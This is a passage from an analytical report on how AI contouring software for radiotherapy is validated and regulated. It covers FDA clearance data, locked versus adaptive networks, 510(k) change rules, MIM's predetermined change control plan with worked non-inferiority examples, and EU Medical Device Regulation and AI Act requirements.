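The most informative test measured the dose each plan would give to the organs twice, once using the program's outlines of the organs and once using clinicians' outlines. The program designs a plan to protect the organs as it has outlined them, so the plan will look safe on those outlines. If the program had missed part of the bladder, for example, the measurement using clinicians' outlines could reveal an overdose that the other would not show. The share of plans that met accepted dose limits had to differ by no more than 5% between the two sets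 of outlines.

Other tests compared the program's plans with those hospitals had used. For cervical cancer, the two sets of plans were within 5% of each other for most structures, but differed by 6% to 13% for the right kidney, bladder and bowel in one type of treatment. The centre attributed the larger differences to cautious contours. When it judged both sets of plans on the clinicians' contours, the difference was within 5% for every healthy organ.

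This rule was also lenient, because if an organ had several dose limits, the program needed to pass on only one of them. Even so, the test is much closer to what matters for patients than a Dice score is, and it needed no new patients. Makers of ordinary contouring software could run a similar test on stored scans by making a plan from the software's contours and measuring the dose on the experts' contours. This would be more work, because the result also depends on the planning method and the prescribed dose.

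### Evidence from patients

All of these tests used existing scans. In a prospective study, researchers decide on the method first and then follow new patients, which shows how the software performs on patients as they arrive at the clinic. An outcome study also measures what happens to the patients, such as whether they live longer or have fewer side effects.

Prospective testing and testing with a human operator are both rare among AI devices. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed the public documents of 717 radiology devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2024. It found prospective testing for 33 devices (5%) and some form of clinical testing for 208 (29%). Only 56 (8%) had been tested with a human operator, although most of the 717 are used to assist people in their work. Six devices had all three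 kinds of test.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked at AI devices in every medical field up to December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered clinical trial, and 30 of those trials were prospective. In 28 of the 34, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit. Three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

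The title of that study claims more than its method can support. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a summary did not mention. They also searched a database of medical papers by device name, but the search was automated and could easily have missed a product that had changed its name, so their count of three is a minimum. There are studies of contouring software in routine use, such as Inverarity and colleagues' NHS evaluation, but that one measured editing and waiting times rather than survival or side effects.

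*Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reported on research that found a much higher share, with clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices (56%). Part of the gap between 56% and 29% may come from what each team counted as clinical, since manufacturers use the word inconsistently. GE had three practitioners rate contours on sample scans and called this clinical testing. Radformation had experts rate contours on outside scans and called this "external clinical testing", but also stated that it had conducted no clinical studies. A reviewer could reasonably count the two companies in the same category or in different ones.

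The shortage of outcome trials is also less worrying for contouring than for some other uses of AI. A clinician edits the contours before treatment, so any effect on survival would probably be small, and a trial would need many patients and several years to detect it. By then, the maker would have replaced the version under test. A more practical study would have clinicians review the software's contours as they normally do and measure the resulting dose. None of the four makers reported such a study. Their user scores measure people's opinions of the contours, not how many errors those people would have missed.

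### What the FDA saw

The main reply to these criticisms is that the public summaries contain only part of the evidence. Siemens, for instance, refers to a complete scientific evaluation report that it gave the FDA but did not publish. MIM checked its contours against clinical guidelines in-house, but its summary omits the results. Sivakumar and colleagues accept that summaries vary in completeness and may leave out details of testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues say that a lack of published evidence does not prove that the FDA's oversight was poor.

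The FDA may have looked closely at these products before clearing them. Its reviewers may well have seen the subgroup scores, sample sizes and baselines that the public cannot see, and they may have had good reasons to accept GE's five missed thresholds.

The possibility of further evidence in unpublished files is a weaker reply to the criticism about patients. Siemens and Radformation both state that they conducted no clinical tests or studies, so their files are unlikely to contain a trial. Extra documents also wouldn't change the rules that the makers published. MIM's rule, for example, allowed a contour into the product after users had scored it below the pass mark.

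## Locked versions and the ordinary rules for changing them

Pre-market tests evaluate one version of a product, so they indicate how it will perform on later patients only if that version stays the same. Makers of contouring software ensure this by using locked algorithms, networks whose parameters do not change in use, so the same scan gives the same contours each time. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning after deployment, perhaps from clinicians' corrections, and its contours for the same scan can change.

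### What stays fixed and what a hospital can set

To keep the software's contours the same, the maker has to lock the pre-processing and post-processing as well as the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Pre-processing prepares the scan, for example by resampling it to a standard voxel size, and post-processing tidies the output. A new smoothing routine could move a contour even if the network had not changed.

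The FDA excludes adaptive algorithms from its product codes for both contouring software and general image-processing software, according to the agency's *Product Classification* database. Makers' descriptions of their products fit this rule. For example, the Finnish company MVision calls its networks "pre-trained, locked, and static" in the file reproduced in Innolitics' *Contour+ (MVision AI Segmentation)*.

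The FDA has a separate code elsewhere in radiology that includes adaptive algorithms, for software that takes measurements from scans and has a change control plan. The maker needs a specific plan for modifying the algorithms, so "adaptive" need not mean a network that learns unsupervised in each hospital.

Hospitals can still change a good deal around a locked network. According to the FDA's published file, Varian's product lets them set up templates that list the structures to outline, then add margins to the contours, combine them or crop them. MVision offers two outlines of the breast, one of which follows the guidelines of RTOG, an American research group. MIM's product contains several generations of networks, presumably so that hospitals can keep using one they have already tested. The FDA file from March 2026 lists six for CT scans of the chest, numbered from 1.0.0 to 4.2.0.

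Two hospitals with the same locked product can therefore send different contours to their planning systems. To reproduce a contour, staff need to know the product's name, the network version and the local settings.

### What locking achieves

Locking keeps MIM's test results relevant because a hospital runs the same network that MIM tested, although the hospital's patients may differ from those in the test.

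Locking a version also makes faults easier to investigate. If a hospital reports that the software missed half a kidney, the maker can run the same scan through the same version and should see the same mistake. With an adaptive system, the network that made the mistake might no longer exist unless someone had saved a copy. Because every hospital on a given version has the same network, the maker knows which customers to warn and can withdraw that version or return those customers to an earlier one.

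These benefits also depend on the surrounding software. The FDA warns makers that upgrading an operating system can have unintended effects on a device's code. A maker who locks the network but lets the software beneath it change has to check that the output is still the same.

Conditions in a clinic can change after the software is locked. A hospital may buy a new scanner, start treating children or adopt a new guideline on where the larynx ends. The network will keep drawing contours as it did before, and they may fit the new conditions less well. This is called drift, and a locked model cannot correct it.

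### Should regulators authorise a system that learns?

*Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019), by Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues, describes the "update problem", which is whether a regulator that has judged a learned system safe and effective should authorise only the version it reviewed or also let the system go on learning. They argued for putting less weight on whether an algorithm is locked and more on continuous monitoring, since a locked model can also become unreliable.

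Contouring gives some reason to let systems learn while in use. Hospitals contour the same anatomy differently, and a network that learned from a hospital's corrections could pick up its conventions. The Siemens larynx contour that took longer to correct than to redraw might have become useful after a few dozen patients. A locked network makes the same mistake on every similar patient, however often clinicians correct it, until the maker releases a new version.

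One argument against an adaptive network is that it would treat clinicians' approvals as correct answers, even though clinicians sometimes approve poor contours because of automation bias. Its errors could then become harder to notice, because the hospital's records would contain the same errors.

Another difficulty is variation. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023), a thesis on AI in medicine, includes a chapter written with Robert Sparrow on two kinds of variation in adaptive systems. Diachronic variation is change over time, and synchronic variation is difference between systems at the same time. In radiotherapy, a doctor who had learned to check the lower end of the rectum might find that the software now made its errors elsewhere. The Sydney hospital's findings about Ethos would also be less useful to other hospitals if each one's copy had learned something different.

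Monitoring would probably not catch a bad update quickly. Suppose a department contours 25 patients a month and an update doubles the rate of gross failures from 1% to 2% of patients. The department would see no failures in 78% of months before the update and in 60% of months after it. If the network changed every month, staff would have almost no evidence about any one version.

Locking looks like the better default for contouring, and it doesn't prevent learning. A maker can collect corrections from many hospitals, have experts review them, retrain the network and test it before releasing a new locked version. Much depends on how quickly the maker can release that version, which is affected by the FDA's rules on changes.

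### When a change needs a new clearance

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. Because the rule covers changes that "could" have such an effect, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) states that good test results do not remove the need for a new 510(k) if the maker's risk assessment found that the change could have a significant effect.

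The FDA says a maker probably also needs a new 510(k) for any change intended to significantly improve safety or effectiveness. The Beijing hospital's new network would almost certainly have counted as such a change if it had been part of a product on the US market.

For other changes, the maker works through a flowchart with four main questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the maker documents it and keeps the record.
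2. Does it only return the software to the specification of the last cleared version? If so, the maker again documents it.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version does not already control, or require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance that are directly tied to the intended use? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).

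If none of the four questions triggers a 510(k), the maker records the change. The maker must still test it, and must restart the flowchart if a result is unexpected.

For each change, the maker compares the new software with the last version the FDA cleared, not with the previous release. Ten small changes can therefore require clearance together even if none would have alone. This limits the gradual decline that critics of predicates worry about, but only between clearances, because each new clearance resets the baseline.

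The maker itself decides whether a change to its device needs a new clearance. FDA inspectors can ask for the records, and the maker cannot legally sell a changed device without a required clearance. But if the maker wrongly decides not to seek clearance, the error may go unnoticed until an inspection or an accident.

### A bug fix, a retrained network and a new use

In *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?*, the FDA counts fixes, patches and tweaks as design changes, so a maker must always review and document them, even if it calls them bug fixes.

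One example in the 2017 guidance is a program for storing scans that should fetch a patient's earlier scans automatically. It fails because its requests do not follow the standard format, so staff have to open the scans by hand. The fix only makes the program meet its existing specification, and the maker can document it without telling the FDA in advance.

In two other examples, a laboratory analyser mixes new records with old ones, and the maker's next step depends on whether the specification was correct. In the first, a programmer made a coding error, and the maker can document the correction. In the second, the written requirement was wrong, so the maker has to change the specification and go on to the third question.

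This distinction is hard to apply to a neural network. A specification can define a valid request for a scan, but not which voxels belong to every future patient's kidney. The specification for a network is usually an average score, so the network may draw a poor kidney contour and still meet it. A maker would struggle to argue that retraining merely restores the cleared version. Retraining also changes the part of the software that does the clinical work, which the FDA calls the core algorithm. The agency warns that a complete rewrite of such an algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims stay the same.

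Makers can often clear a retrained network through a shorter route, the Special 510(k). The FDA aims to decide these in 30 days, instead of the 90 it allows for a Traditional 510(k). *The Special 510(k) Program* (2019) sets three conditions. The maker must be changing its own device. Any tests must use well-established methods, which can include those from the maker's earlier clearance. And FDA staff must be able to judge the results from a summary, without the full test reports.

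MIM used this route for the version the FDA cleared in February 2025, which included 4.2.0 networks for the chest and abdomen. The version from November 2023 had only older networks for those regions. The FDA took 27 days to decide, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

A Special 510(k) can also cover a very large update. Innolitics' *AutoContour (RADAC V5)* describes one that Radformation submitted in February 2026. The update raised the number of contouring models from 295 to 482, partly by adding models from Limbus Contour, another Radformation product. The intended use did not change, and the FDA cleared the new version in 30 days.

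The speed is reasonable if the tests are sound, because there is little point in reviewing a familiar method from scratch. But a weak pass mark can also become part of a familiar method. A rule like MIM's two passes out of three could carry over from one version to the next, with FDA staff seeing only a summary of the results.

The FDA rejects some attempts to use the short route. In slides on a trial of the current conditions, it reported receiving 476 Special 510(k)s between October 2018 and July 2019 and converting 25% to full ones. The lack of a well-established method was the reason in 59% of the conversions. The files it cleared took 43 days on average, so the FDA often missed its 30-day target even on the short route.

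A new use generally needs the full route. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of a program for processing chest X-rays wants to add a feature that highlights and measures lung nodules. The maker can't use a Special 510(k) because the earlier clearance included no method for testing this feature, and testing it would require clinical tests on patients with and without nodules. If the FDA regarded the new purpose as a different intended use, the maker would also need a different predicate or De Novo classification.

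The type of 510(k) a company submits does not reliably indicate the size of the change. MVision described its 2024 version of Contour+ as "an incremental minor version release" with the same intended use, yet submitted a full 510(k). Radformation obtained clearance for its much larger expansion through a Special 510(k).

Changes that makers put through without a new submission are harder to follow. When a maker next submits a 510(k), the FDA expects it to describe earlier changes that would have belonged in the original file, but the public may never see that description. MIM's files may show one such change. The version from April 2023 had networks numbered 3.0.0, and the FDA (2023) file from that November lists 3.1.0 networks in their place. MIM's discussion of the changes mentions only the new 4.1.0 networks. MIM may have made the 3.1.0 update without a new submission, or included it in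 the November submission without discussing it there.

### How often MIM updates its product

MIM's contouring line gives a rough measure of the pace these rules allow. The FDA has cleared seven versions since 2020.

| Cleared | Route | Days from filing to clearance | Months since previous clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2020 | Full | 220 | |
| 20 October 2021 | Full | 231 | 16 |
| 3 February 2022 | Special | 45 | 3 |
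| 6 April 2023 | Full | 111 | 14 |
| 8 November 2023 | Not stated | 145 | 7 |
| 3 February 2025 | Special | 27 | 15 |
| 27 March 2026 | Full | 179 | 14 |

FDA pages, such as the FDA record for February 2022 and the FDA (2023) letter for April 2023, confirm the last five clearance dates. The first two dates come from copies of FDA data in 510k Database's *K193252 Contour ProtegeAI* and 510k Database's *K210632 Contour ProtegeAI*. The filing dates for the April 2023 and March 2026 clearances also come from third-party records (510k Database's *K223774 Contour ProtégéAI* and a page titled *Contour ProtégéAI+*, respectively). The 145-day figure is the least certain because the FDA's letter gives only the date the agency received later material.

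On average, the FDA cleared a new version every eleven and a half months, after a review of 137 days (136 without the uncertain figure). The four reviews listed as full took an average of 185 days, compared with 36 for the two Specials. These are calendar days, so they probably include time MIM spent answering the FDA's questions.

Review time explains only part of the yearly pace. MIM had a file under review about 41% of the time between its first filing in November 2019 and the clearance in March 2026. After the November 2023 clearance, it waited 14 months before filing again. It may have needed that time to collect scans and train networks. The cost of preparing a submission may also have encouraged it to combine improvements into one large release, in which case the rules slowed it down even when the FDA had nothing from MIM to review.

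A delay of a few months is tolerable for a modest improvement to a contour that a clinician will edit anyway. It is harder to defend when the maker already has a network that fails much less often, because hospitals must keep using the worse one during the review. MIM's March 2026 clearance included a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company release certain new and retrained networks without another 510(k).

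## Change control plans cleared in advance

With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA reviews an update before the maker has built it. The maker submits the plan with the device, listing the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA clears both, the maker can later run the tests and release the changed software without another 510(k).

### From discussion paper to law

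The FDA proposed the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019. It divided a plan into "pre-specifications", which set out the changes the maker intended, and an "algorithm change protocol", which set out how the maker would carry out and test them. Makers would also have had to update the agency on how their software performed in real use, according to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

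In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets manufacturers change a device without a new 510(k) if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared. The device must keep its intended use and remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require performance standards for the changes, suitable labelling, and notification if the device does not work as intended. The section applies to all devices, with or without AI.

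The FDA published draft guidance on change control plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, titled *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024). The August 2025 reissue has the same title and keeps the plan's three parts (FDA, 2025). The guidance is not binding. Plans are also optional, as agency staff explained in a webinar on the 2024 version (FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025), so a maker can continue to file a 510(k) for each major change.

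### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms.

The first part of its plan, the description of modifications, states this change and the reason for it. It also states how often the maker expects to update the program, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes, because its staff have to judge each one in advance.

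The second part, the modification protocol, covers data, retraining, testing and release. In the example, the false alarm rate must fall significantly, and the program's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a stated margin of the original device's. If the new version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The maker may repeat the test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Repeating the test is sensible if a file was corrupt, for example, but the option also gives the maker a reason to look for an outside cause.

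The protocol should also explain how the maker will keep its test data separate from development. This becomes harder with every release. If a maker scores ten candidate networks on the same 40 scans and releases the best, part of that network's score is probably luck. The FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent this kind of bias.

The third part is the impact assessment. The maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes could affect one another, and the combined effect of making them all. For each change, it compares the changed device with the original.

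### What a plan cannot cover

A plan cannot change the device's intended use, and the FDA generally expects the indications for use to stay the same too. Suppose the retrained alarm program turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker would need a new submission to add that claim, even though the plan allowed the retraining, because the protocol has no method for testing predictions.

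MIM's stated intended use excludes detecting or contouring lesions. MIM therefore cannot use its change control plan to add brain metastases, which Siemens and Varian added through new 510(k)s.

A maker can also depart from a plan while making a change that is on the list. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. In its letter to MIM, the FDA warned that releasing such a change without a required 510(k) would make the product legally "adulterated" and "misbranded". The agency can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

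Enforcement depends heavily on the maker, which decides whether a release fits the plan and keeps the evidence in its own records. When it next files for clearance, it should summarise the changes made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. The ordinary rules also rely on makers to judge their own changes, but a plan extends this to changes that would otherwise need a clearance.

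The FDA reviews the first plan in full. A maker generally cannot use the short Special 510(k) route to obtain a plan, but may be able to use it to amend one it already has.

### What MIM may change

MIM's previous version had no plan. The one that the FDA cleared with K253270 in March 2026 allows five kinds of change:

1. new networks for CT or MR scans
2. new networks for cone-beam CT scans
3. retraining a network on better or more varied data
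4. retraining a network on a design the FDA has already cleared
5. using existing CT networks on cone-beam CT scans.

Staff use a cone-beam CT scanner built into the treatment machine to check the patient's position before a session. Its images are usually less clear than those of a planning CT. MIM's plan covers one such imaging system, IRIS, on three models of treatment machine made by Elekta.

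The permission to add new networks is the broadest of the five. The full plan names the networks and contours that MIM may add and the guidelines they must follow, but the public summary omits the list, so outsiders cannot tell how many organs could be added. GE HealthCare, which sells the product, expects the plan to help it cover more parts of the body and more types of scan, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to GE HealthCare's AI-Enabled Auto-Contouring Software* (2026).

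The fourth change could also have wide effects. MIM's new male pelvis network uses a different design from before, with three networks that work in sequence to find a region and then outline the organs in it. The FDA has cleared this design, so MIM can apparently use it to retrain networks for other parts of the body. The published tests of the design cover only the male pelvis.

The fifth change applies the unchanged network to a different kind of image. MIM must retest and rename the network before releasing it for this use. The retest matters because a locked network can perform quite differently on noisier scans.

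### The tests for each release

As in the tests before clearance, each structure must pass two tests out of three. The tests themselves are different:

| Test | New network | Retrained or reused network |
|---|---|---|
| MDA | Below 3 mm | Below 3 mm, and non-inferior to the latest release |
| Dice | Above 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8 for a small, medium or large structure | Above a floor based on published performance, and non-inferior to the latest release |
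| Average user score | At least 3 out of 5 | At least 3 out of 5 |

For retrained networks, this standard is in one respect tougher than the one MIM met to get its clearance. MIM got clearance by comparing its networks with an old atlas program, but under the plan it must compare a retrained network with the latest release that outlines the same structure.

New networks have no earlier release to match, so MIM uses fixed limits. It based its criteria on recommendations from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine and on the criteria for two cleared products, Radformation's AutoContour and a GE program for MR scans. The Dice floors are the same as Radformation's and have the same weakness, since the result can depend on whether the maker calls a structure small or medium.

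The fixed limits would exclude some poor contours. If the 28 structures in MIM's March 2026 networks had been added under the plan, 26 would have passed on their average scores. The bowel would have failed, with a Dice score of 0.43 and an MDA of 4.41 mm. The sigmoid colon, with a Dice score of 0.58 and an MDA of 9.18 mm, would have passed only if MIM had classed it as small.

The 3 mm limit is the same for organs of every size, which makes it very weak for small ones. For a sphere with a radius of 21 mm, roughly the size of a prostate, a contour drawn 3 mm too far inward all round leaves out 37% of the volume. For a sphere with a radius of 5 mm, about the size of an optic chiasm, the same error leaves out 94%. At that size, a contour with an MDA just below 3 mm would still meet the limit but should fail the Dice test, so the structure's release would depend on the users' ratings.

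MIM also has to check each network as a whole. It measures added path length, as it did before clearance, and its staff compare the contours with clinical guidelines. It must test subgroups by age, sex, scanner, use of contrast agent and institution, and add others if the reason for retraining makes them relevant. For example, a network retrained to perform better on scans with metal hip implants might need a separate test on patients who have them.

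For each subgroup, MIM can show either clinical non-inferiority or "statistical homogeneity", which normally means that a test found no significant difference between groups. The second is easy to meet when the subgroup is small, and the summary gives no minimum size.

When a release is ready, MIM tells customers by email or through a member of staff. The release notes describe the changes and any cautions, and MIM adds the test results to its user guides and white papers. Customers then decide whether to install the update.

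### A retrained prostate contour

Suppose MIM retrains the male pelvis network on more patients with hip implants. The new network does better on those patients but slightly worse on the prostate overall. MIM tests both networks on 40 scans. The old network gets the same prostate scores as in the March 2026 file, with an average Dice of 0.85 (standard deviation 0.08) and an average MDA of 1.52 mm (standard deviation 0.80 mm). The new network has an average Dice of 0.80 (standard deviation 0.10) and an average MDA of 1.90 mm (standard deviation 1.00 mm). Users give its contours an average rating of 3.5.

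MIM's summary does not state the margins for comparing a retrained network with the latest release. If they are the same as before clearance, 0.1 for Dice and 2 mm for MDA, the lower bound of the difference in Dice is

L = (0.80 − 0.85) − 1.645 × √(0.10²/40 + 0.08²/40) ≈ −0.083

This is above −0.1, so the new network is non-inferior on Dice. The other results are as follows:

| Check | Limit | Result | Outcome |
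|---|---|---|---|
| Dice against latest release | Lower bound above −0.1 | −0.083 | Pass |
| Dice against floor | Based on published performance | Average of 0.80 | Depends on the floor |
| MDA against latest release | Upper bound below 2 mm | 0.71 mm | Pass |
| MDA against ceiling | Upper bound below 3 mm | 2.16 mm | Pass |
| User score | At least 3 | 3.5 | Pass |

The new network fails the Dice test if the floor is the published score of 0.85, but passes if it is 0.75. MIM's summary allows for "a clinically acceptable margin of error" without giving a figure, so an outsider cannot tell which floor applies. The prostate passes overall either way, because it needs only two passes and already has them on MDA and user score.

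MIM could therefore release a network whose prostate contours are worse than the previous version's on both geometric measures, provided it also passes the wider checks. That might be a reasonable trade, since patients with hip implants may gain more than the others lose, and clinicians will edit the contours anyway. Problems arise when a manufacturer makes several such trades.

### How small losses add up

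Small losses can add up under a plan, as they can along a chain of predicates. If the plan allows each release to be worse than the one before by any amount less than a margin d, n releases can together lose almost n × d. How far performance can fall depends on what else the maker has to compare each new version with.

In MIM's plan, the main protection is the Dice floor based on "historically published" performance. This could mean the score in the March 2026 file, which would stay fixed. It could also mean the score in the latest white paper, which MIM will update with each release. Suppose the prostate starts at 0.85, the margin against the latest release is 0.1, and the floor is 0.05 below the published score. The lowest average scores that could pass the Dice test would then be:

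| Release | No floor | Floor tied to the first published score | Floor tied to the latest published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Fourth | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

A minimum score tied to the first score stops the decline at once, while one that moves with each release only slows it. Sampling error makes the comparison with the latest release somewhat stricter than the table suggests. With 40 scans as variable as those in the prostate example, the measured loss in one release could be at most about 0.067.

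In MIM's plan, a structure can fall below even a fixed Dice floor and still pass on the other two tests, MDA and user score. The prostate's average error could almost double from 1.52 mm before reaching the 3 mm MDA ceiling, and could exceed that ceiling if the structure passed on Dice and user score.

The added path length test may hold the network as a whole to a fixed baseline. MIM's plan applies its "established" criteria, which before clearance meant a comparison with the atlas. The atlas does not change, so its performance cannot decline along with the product's. But the current pelvic network is so much better than the atlas that its average added path length could grow by about 55% before the two were equal.

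In its guidance, the FDA recommends the simpler protection of testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. If the margin against the original is also d, the total loss stays within about d however many releases follow. According to its public summary, MIM will compare new or retrained networks with the cleared predicate device "when appropriate", but the summary gives no rule for when that is. The non-inferiority tests it lists for each structure compare the new version only with the latest release. The full plan may always require a comparison with a fixed earlier version, or the FDA may have accepted the Dice floor as a substitute.

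*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The update had to meet the same fixed targets as the original device for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). Fibresolve's maker also checked that the results for subgroups were non-inferior to the previous version's. The fixed targets limit how far overall performance can decline, and the comparison can reveal a decline in one group of patients.

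Section 515C requires a new device to be compared with its predicate as the FDA cleared it, without any changes later made under the plan. If MIM uses its March 2026 version as the predicate for its next 510(k), it can't use a weaker later release as the baseline. However, once the FDA clears a version that includes the planned changes, that version can become a predicate.

Nobody is likely to intend a steady decline. MIM has a commercial reason to improve its contours, and hospitals can refuse an update. The more realistic risk is that each update helps one group of patients but produces slightly worse contours for the rest, and that nobody compares the latest version with the first.

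### Separate releases, with no learning in use

Under its plan, MIM retrains a network in-house, tests it and releases it as a new version. The network a hospital installs does not learn from that hospital's corrections, so the plan does not make the product an adaptive algorithm.

Under its guidance, the FDA will also consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, or in which each hospital gets its own version. It suggests that makers set boundaries for automatic updates. In the 2025 webinar, FDA staff said that the guidance also applied to continuously learning devices and to generative AI. They had no specific recommendations for generative AI and advised makers to consult the agency before filing. Contouring software that learned continuously would also have to fall outside the usual product code, which excludes adaptive algorithms.

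Separate releases keep the main benefit of a locked algorithm, since each set of test results applies to an identifiable version. They also make a plan much easier to review, because FDA staff can judge in advance whether a test on stored scans is good enough for a retrained prostate network. They would find it far harder to judge a network that might change after every patient, with no pause for testing.

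### How many devices have plans

Few AI devices have a plan so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 (5.4%), the first dating from the third quarter of 2023. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, the researchers called the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and concluded that makers face barriers nobody has yet identified.

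Timing probably explains part of the low figure, since the final guidance came out only in December 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of records up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, about 4% of the 870 on the FDA's list. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025. The work of filing may also deter makers, who generally have to submit a full 510(k) to add a plan to a device already on the market. A company that updates its product once a year may not save enough from a plan to justify that work.

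Public descriptions of these plans vary in completeness. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four for 72% of the devices with plans. Of the plans that covered notification, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 30% used direct correspondence and 18% used release notes; some used more than one method. A clinician could easily miss a change that appears only in a revised manual.

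The radiology review scored the public documents for completeness out of 8, with an average of 5 and a range of 0 to 8. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand, so even a count of the plans is less certain than it looks.

None of the public summaries in the review described continuous performance monitoring or specified how much drift would lead the maker to retrain. MIM's summary similarly refers to "specific retraining triggers" but does not name them. The unpublished plans may include such details. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will monitor performance after an update and whether they have a plan to return devices to the previous version. The answers could matter as much as the test scores to a hospital deciding whether to install a release.

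## How Europe, the United Kingdom and other countries handle clearance and updates

In the European Union, the maker of a contouring product hires a notified body to assess it, rather than seeking clearance from a public agency. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The maker doesn't need a predicate, but it has to show that its product meets the safety and performance requirements of the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

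### Risk class and the CE mark

Rule 11 of the regulation classifies software by the harm that a decision based on its output could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

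Contours inform treatment, so class IIa is the minimum. A higher class could be justified because an overdose to the spinal cord can paralyse a patient, but an assessor may take into account that a clinician checks the contour first. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, advised NICE that most contouring products would probably be class IIa or higher under MHRA guidance.

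A device's class affects how many technical files the notified body has to read. The notified body audits the maker's quality system for both class IIa and class IIb devices, but it can sample the files, according to guidance from MDCG (2025), the group through which national regulators coordinate EU device policy. Before issuing a certificate, it must assess at least one representative device from each generic group in class IIb, and at least one from each broader category in class IIa. A company with several class IIa programs in one category could therefore be certified after the notified body had examined only one program's file. In the US, every new product needs its own 510(k).

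Each file includes a clinical evaluation, the maker's case that the device is safe, works as intended and benefits patients. The evidence can come from published studies, tests on stored scans or a trial. A maker can also use clinical data from another company's device if it shows that the two are equivalent, so Europe also allows comparison with older products. Once the maker has its certificate, it declares that the product conforms to the law and adds the CE mark, which allows the product to be sold throughout the EU.

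### What the public can see

The public can see much less of this than of a 510(k). The regulation requires a published summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. For a contouring program in class IIa or IIb, the EU's device database holds details of the product and its certificate, but no test results or pass marks.

Outsiders know that MIM's optic chiasm contour was rated poorly only because the FDA published MIM's summary. A European notified body might have rejected that contour, or might never have read the file. European hospitals can ask makers for their test results, but nobody outside the system can compare the standards that different notified bodies accept.

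### Planned changes under the AI Act

After certification, a maker must tell its notified body about any substantial changes it plans to make to its quality system or to the range of devices that system covers. If the notified body has certified the file of an individual device, it must also approve changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The device regulation has no explicit procedure for approving such changes in advance.

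The EU AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, treats a medical device that contains AI as high-risk if the device rules require a notified body to assess it. Nearly all commercial contouring software falls into this category. Its makers have further duties on training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The notified body checks these as part of the device assessment rather than in a separate procedure.

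European hospitals that build software for their own use don't need a notified body if they meet certain conditions, and MDCG concludes that their software is therefore not high-risk. Such a hospital could replace a home-built network, as the Beijing cancer hospital did, without an outside body assessing the new one first.

For high-risk systems, Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale do not count as substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical file at the first assessment.

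Planned updates to contouring software may not need this exception, which seems to leave them out because the software's networks are locked and do not learn in use. Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change is a substantial modification only if the maker did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment. If MIM's European file described a future retraining of its pelvic network, the retrained version should therefore not count as a substantial modification.

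MDCG supports this broader reading. It also advises that a change assessed in advance should not count as a change to the certified device under the device regulation. Otherwise, a maker could avoid a new assessment under one law but still need one under the other. This is only guidance, and a court could read the two laws differently.

The Act also gives much less detail than the FDA's guidance on change control plans. MDCG asks makers to specify the changes clearly, state the device's initial performance and explain how they will validate later versions. It doesn't ask them to compare each release with the original device, so a notified body would have to require that comparison to stop small losses in performance from adding up.

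### Later dates and a possible exit from the Act

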